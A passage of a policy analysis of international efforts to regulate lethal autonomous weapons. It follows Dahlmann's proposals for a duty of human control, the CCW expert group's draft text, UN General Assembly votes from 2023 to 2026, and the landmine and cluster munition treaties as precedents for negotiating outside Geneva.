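The expert group's draft text adopted part of this thinking. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood on 18 December 2025, provisionally described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target. This functional definition covers Dahlmann's case of a network in which one machine finds the target and another fires. It would also cover the border gun, even if its cameras and barrel were a kilometre apart.

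The elements that the group adopted in September 2026 contain no prohibitions, as the ICRC complained, so they do not amount to a two-tier approach. Unpredictable weapons would have been an obvious candidate for the prohibited tier. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, had already found that views were partly converging on such a tier. A stronger text would have to come from the next round of drafting.

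One objection to a full two-tier text is that its prohibitions would only restate IHL. IHL already bars an army from using a weapon it can neither direct nor stop, because the army cannot keep that weapon from hitting civilians. In 2019 Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States argued similarly that existing law was enough.

Dahlmann and her co-authors concede part of this, since they derive the duty of human control indirectly from IHL. But they also note that no treaty contains this duty, so each government can dispute the derivation. Legal reviews of new weapons don't resolve such disputes. Austria pointed out in 2019 that states conduct these reviews at their own discretion and that the reviews create no international standard, and iPRAW added that reviewers may find it hard to assess components based on machine learning. A prohibition could settle the question before anyone builds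 the weapon.

The objection does hold if the threshold for prohibition is very high. In their 2021 agreement, Germany's incoming coalition parties rejected LAWS that are "completely" outside human control. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, and the border gun with an off switch would still be allowed. Most of the practical value of the two-tier approach would then have to come from regulating the weapons below that threshold.

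The other objection is that the approach, at least as Dahlmann summarised it, draws the line by degree of autonomy, not by target, and so lacks a ban on systems that target people. The ICRC has asked for a separate ban on such autonomous weapons since 2021. Delegations raised the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects in 2019, though Ireland, for one, considered it irrelevant. That year, EU negotiators used the distinction in draft rules for the European Defence Fund, agreeing to refuse money for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over "strikes against humans".

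This objection has some force against Dahlmann's own proposal. She argues from dignity that a machine must not reduce a person to a data point. At the border, a duty of human control meets this concern if a human judges each person before the gun fires, but not if the human only supervises a gun that selects people by itself. The 2021 paper does not clearly exclude the latter. A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply. It would forbid the autonomous border gun but not MANTIS or the missile defence at sea, which roughly matches how the authors rank the three cases.

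Such a ban makes more sense as an addition to the duty of human control than as a replacement for it, because a weapon that attacks only trucks also kills their drivers, and civilians may be standing nearby.

### A German concept of human control

Most of Dahlmann's recommendations to Germany concern work it could do at home. In 2019 she and Dickow wanted the defence ministry to define human control in a strategy document. The 2021 paper also addressed parliament. A ban on LAWS had failed in the Bundestag because several parliamentary groups objected to the lack of a definition and did not want to restrict the technology too early, but the paper described an emerging cross-party consensus on a duty of human control. It also called on the armed forces to explain how such a duty fits with the possible need to fight at machine speed, and how it would affect Germany's defence if an attacker accepted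 more automation.

By May 2023 Dahlmann still saw little national guidance beyond two sentences in the coalition agreement. The United States had issued a directive in 2012 and had just updated it, a French ethics commission had published a comprehensive report, and a committee of the British House of Lords was examining the subject. She did not necessarily agree with what these countries had written, but parliaments and the public could at least respond to it.

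Dahlmann considered the matter urgent because arms projects with German participation already included autonomous functions, and the companies were largely free to decide whether and how to give humans a role. Their choices of screens, controls and training data determine what an operator can later understand and stop. For example, a company that builds a border gun largely decides the operator's role in advance if it shows the operator only the targets that the software has selected.

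Dahlmann therefore demanded a national concept of human control covering both design and use, which could serve as a red line for arms projects and help Germany contribute to international rules. She considered the seven-state paper and NATO's rather opaque efforts insufficient. She suggested a strategy paper by the armed forces and a position from the Bundestag. She also wanted a broad public debate that, unlike the German debate on armed drones, would not take ten years or be led by the defence ministry.

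## The UN General Assembly and other forums

States that want binding rules on LAWS can pursue them outside the CCW. They can write a treaty among themselves outside the United Nations or take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto.

For a treaty outside the UN, one government usually invites whoever is interested, and the participants make their own rules of procedure. Governments that dislike the aim tend to stay at home, so the others can agree on a stricter text. In the General Assembly, a draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. A majority is enough to pass it, but it isn't binding. Computer Weekly pointed out in its coverage of the first LAWS resolution that only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions.

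The Assembly can still produce a treaty. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted the text by vote within a week. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017, which the Austrian ambassador Kmentt helped design, came from a conference that the Assembly convened by majority, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty made this way binds only the states that ratify it, just like one made outside the UN. Moving to the Assembly would prevent a single state from blocking the text, but Russia and the United States could still ignore the result.

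### What Dahlmann expected

In her 2017 talk, Dahlmann said that a move to another forum would become likely if states found no common ground, and gave the ban on anti-personnel mines as an example. In March 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow wrote only that the process "could be transferred" to a forum outside the UN, but added a time frame of one to two years. They gave this as one reason the diplomats were under time pressure, so the possible transfer was also an incentive to compromise.

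The two years ended in March 2021, and no government has yet opened treaty negotiations elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the CCW never failed completely. It produced something every few years, such as the guiding principles in 2019 and a better mandate in 2023, so leaving could seem premature each time.

In their 2019 forecast, Dahlmann and Dickow counted only two UN forums that had dealt with autonomous weapons, the Human Rights Council and the CCW, and gave the General Assembly no role. The Assembly became a forum for the subject in October 2022, when 70 states made a joint statement on it in the First Committee. In her written statement to the Bundestag subcommittee in May 2023, Dahlmann described a group of 70 states around Austria that had used the Assembly to press for more substantial results in the CCW. She heard an undertone that a change of forum was "denkbar" (conceivable).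 She didn't recommend such a change or say which forum she had in mind.

In her slides of April 2024, Dahlmann includes "UN GA" on a timeline of the talks without arguing for or against it. She doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the Assembly's role since then, and IFSH's list of her selected publications has nothing newer than 2024. The following discussion of later resolutions therefore tests her earlier views and does not report her own assessment of those resolutions.

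### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Both of Dahlmann's precedents began in the CCW. In 1996 its members tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban within about a year, and they signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It entered into force in 1999.

The case of cluster munitions is closer to the present one. The CCW Review Conference of November 2006 refused to start negotiations and asked experts to continue discussing the subject. Norway immediately announced its own negotiations, the "Oslo Process", which led to a treaty that states signed in December 2008 and that entered into force in 2010. The CCW kept working on a weaker protocol of its own until that effort failed in 2011. A new mandate for experts, like the one of November 2026, therefore doesn't necessarily stop a determined government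 from negotiating outside the CCW.

Dahlmann and Dickow write that a ban outside the UN could influence what other states consider acceptable, but would "initially" have no legal effect on those that stay out. That could change if the ban became customary law, which can happen when enough states follow a rule and regard it as a duty. However, a state that objects clearly and consistently from the start can usually avoid being bound by custom, and Russia and the United States would certainly object.

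The two treaties partly support the claim about influence. The United States never joined the mine ban, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2022 it limited their use to the defence of South Korea. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, decided to stop making them, partly because it could no longer count on approval for exports. Then the war in Ukraine made both weapons look useful again. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both extensively.

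Dahlmann and Dickow worried that a treaty would not bind outsiders. The recent withdrawals show that it may also lose members who feel threatened by an outsider, a problem the 2019 paper did not discuss. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and in the same year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. All five border Russia. Both treaties let a member leave with six months' notice unless it is at war.

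The departures from the mine ban shouldn't be exaggerated. The great majority of its members have stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The ban lasted more than 25 years before anyone left, and in that time its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines.

A treaty on LAWS would probably have a harder time than the ban on landmines. A mine in the ground or a child who has lost a leg is visible evidence of a violation. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a person was supervising a drone when it fired, and Dahlmann and Dickow already foresaw that a software update could change the answer. Governments can't easily shame each other over something they can't observe. The competition for speed that worries Dahlmann would also give members a stronger reason to leave the treaty than mines did.

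However, members might have to give up less. Finland had to renounce anti-personnel mines entirely, whereas a duty of human control would let it keep its air defences and use autonomous functions under supervision. A moderate treaty might therefore lose fewer members than a strict one, although campaigners would like it less.

### What the General Assembly has done

The Assembly has dealt with LAWS every year since 2023:

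- **2023:** Austria and ten other countries proposed the first resolution. The Assembly adopted it in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states. His report of August 2024 drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups.
- **2024:** The First Committee approved the second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots reported. In the full Assembly, 166 states voted for it on 2 December. It ordered informal consultations in New York.
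- **2025:** The vote in the First Committee was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In the text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed on 1 December, states called on CCW members to work towards completing their elements "with a view to future negotiations".
- **2026:** In October the First Committee called for negotiations. The headline figure in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* is 163 in favour. The United States and Russia were among those voting against.

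These figures show broad support for addressing the subject, but voting for a resolution does not commit a state to joining a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a legally binding instrument in November 2026, so at least 65 of the 163 states had not backed one.

The consultations took place in May 2025 and had no power to negotiate. Minor (2024) explains in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* that they were the first talks among all UN members in New York specifically on this topic. They were to last only two days because states opposed to discussions outside the CCW had pushed hard for a limit. Observer states and international and regional organisations could also take part. Stop Killer Robots hoped that participants would examine ethics and human rights, which get less attention in Geneva. Kmentt thought the consultations could also give the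 Dutch chair of the expert group a wider range of views for the draft.

The Assembly has also opened a separate discussion of artificial intelligence in the military. According to a UN transcript of the First Committee's 2025 session, the Netherlands proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, and 63 states had already co-sponsored the draft. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was the first of its kind under UN auspices. It covered more uses than LAWS, including targeting software, which can influence a strike even if a person fires the weapon. Dahlmann's 2024 slides had listed such decision-support systems among the things the LAWS debate does not cover.

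### Pressure on Geneva

So far the Assembly has put pressure on the CCW but has not replaced it, as the 2025 resolution shows especially clearly. The resolution praises the expert group's progress and asks CCW members to finish the work. It also calls for more countries to join the convention, which suggests that the majority is not about to leave it. It encourages further exchanges among states but does not order a new round of consultations on LAWS.

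Its main sponsor describes the purpose similarly. In April 2026 Kmentt said that the resolutions had "formulated clear expectations" towards the expert group, and that he hoped the group's text would become the basis for negotiations. He invited all states to the Review Conference, if necessary as observers. Dahlmann's reading of May 2023, that the 70 states wanted more from the CCW while hinting that they could go elsewhere, also fits the later resolutions.

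The pressure may have had some effect. The First Committee approved its first resolution on 1 November 2023, and later that month CCW states told their experts to formulate elements of an instrument, although the mandate was due for renewal anyway. The same method achieved less in 2026, when the Review Conference dropped the word "negotiate" only weeks after 163 states had voted for the call for negotiations. Large votes in New York may help states get more work done in Geneva, but they have not persuaded the governments that reject a binding result.

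Those governments do seem to care about the Assembly, since they fought over the length of an informal meeting. They may fear that talks without a veto would give the majority practice in working without them.

### Whether to leave

Until the Review Conference, most supporters of a treaty wanted to negotiate it in Geneva. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", Automated Decision Research reported. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to support a mandate for a CCW protocol. The following month Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the expert group to adopt the draft text as it stood or a stronger version, and warned that anything less would undo 12 years of progress.

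After the conference some of them changed their advice. Løvold, of the international law advocacy group Lex International, concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to pursue rules "elsewhere". The group's founder, Beatrice Fihn, said that the decision only postponed the problem for two more years, according to the Associated Press.

The veto is their main argument, but they have others. More than 60 UN members are outside the CCW, and Kmentt told an Asian security forum that the gap was particularly large in its region. He expects autonomous weapons to be cheap and to spread easily, so countries that will never build them may still face them. He says the Assembly "democratizes" the discussion because these countries can take part. The Assembly can also discuss peace and security and police use of such weapons, which a treaty based on IHL covers poorly.

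Besides influencing opinion, a treaty without the great powers could forbid its members to produce, buy or export weapons that lack human control, and so make such weapons harder for smaller armies and armed groups to obtain. Allies of the United States would have to decide which American systems they could use or host. Germany might join because the treaty would give its arms projects the red line that Dahlmann wants, or it might stay out if the government feared trouble within NATO.

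Defenders of the CCW can point to the guiding principles, in which all its members called the convention an appropriate framework. The CCW also has the military and legal experts. If the majority left, Russia and the United States would no longer have to explain themselves to it, and small delegations would struggle to follow two sets of talks. Leaving could also produce two competing rules, a strict one for states without the weapons and a loose one for states that have them. The Geneva talks are also still progressing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

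These arguments are stronger against leaving Geneva than against starting a parallel process. Kmentt himself says that a single forum isn't enough, and governments can draft a treaty elsewhere while their experts continue in the CCW, as they did with cluster munitions. Opponents would call this bad faith and might use it as an excuse to block the CCW text, but they have already been blocking a binding text without that excuse.

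Deciding when to start is harder. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who thinks that a new Oslo Process depends on what the experts achieve in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority then has the will to leave. Waiting until 2028 would make it easier to win over cautious governments, since they could say that they had given the CCW every chance. It would also give armies two more years to buy the weapons and get used to them. The hint about leaving that Dahlmann heard in 2023 also becomes less convincing each time the majority repeats it but stays.
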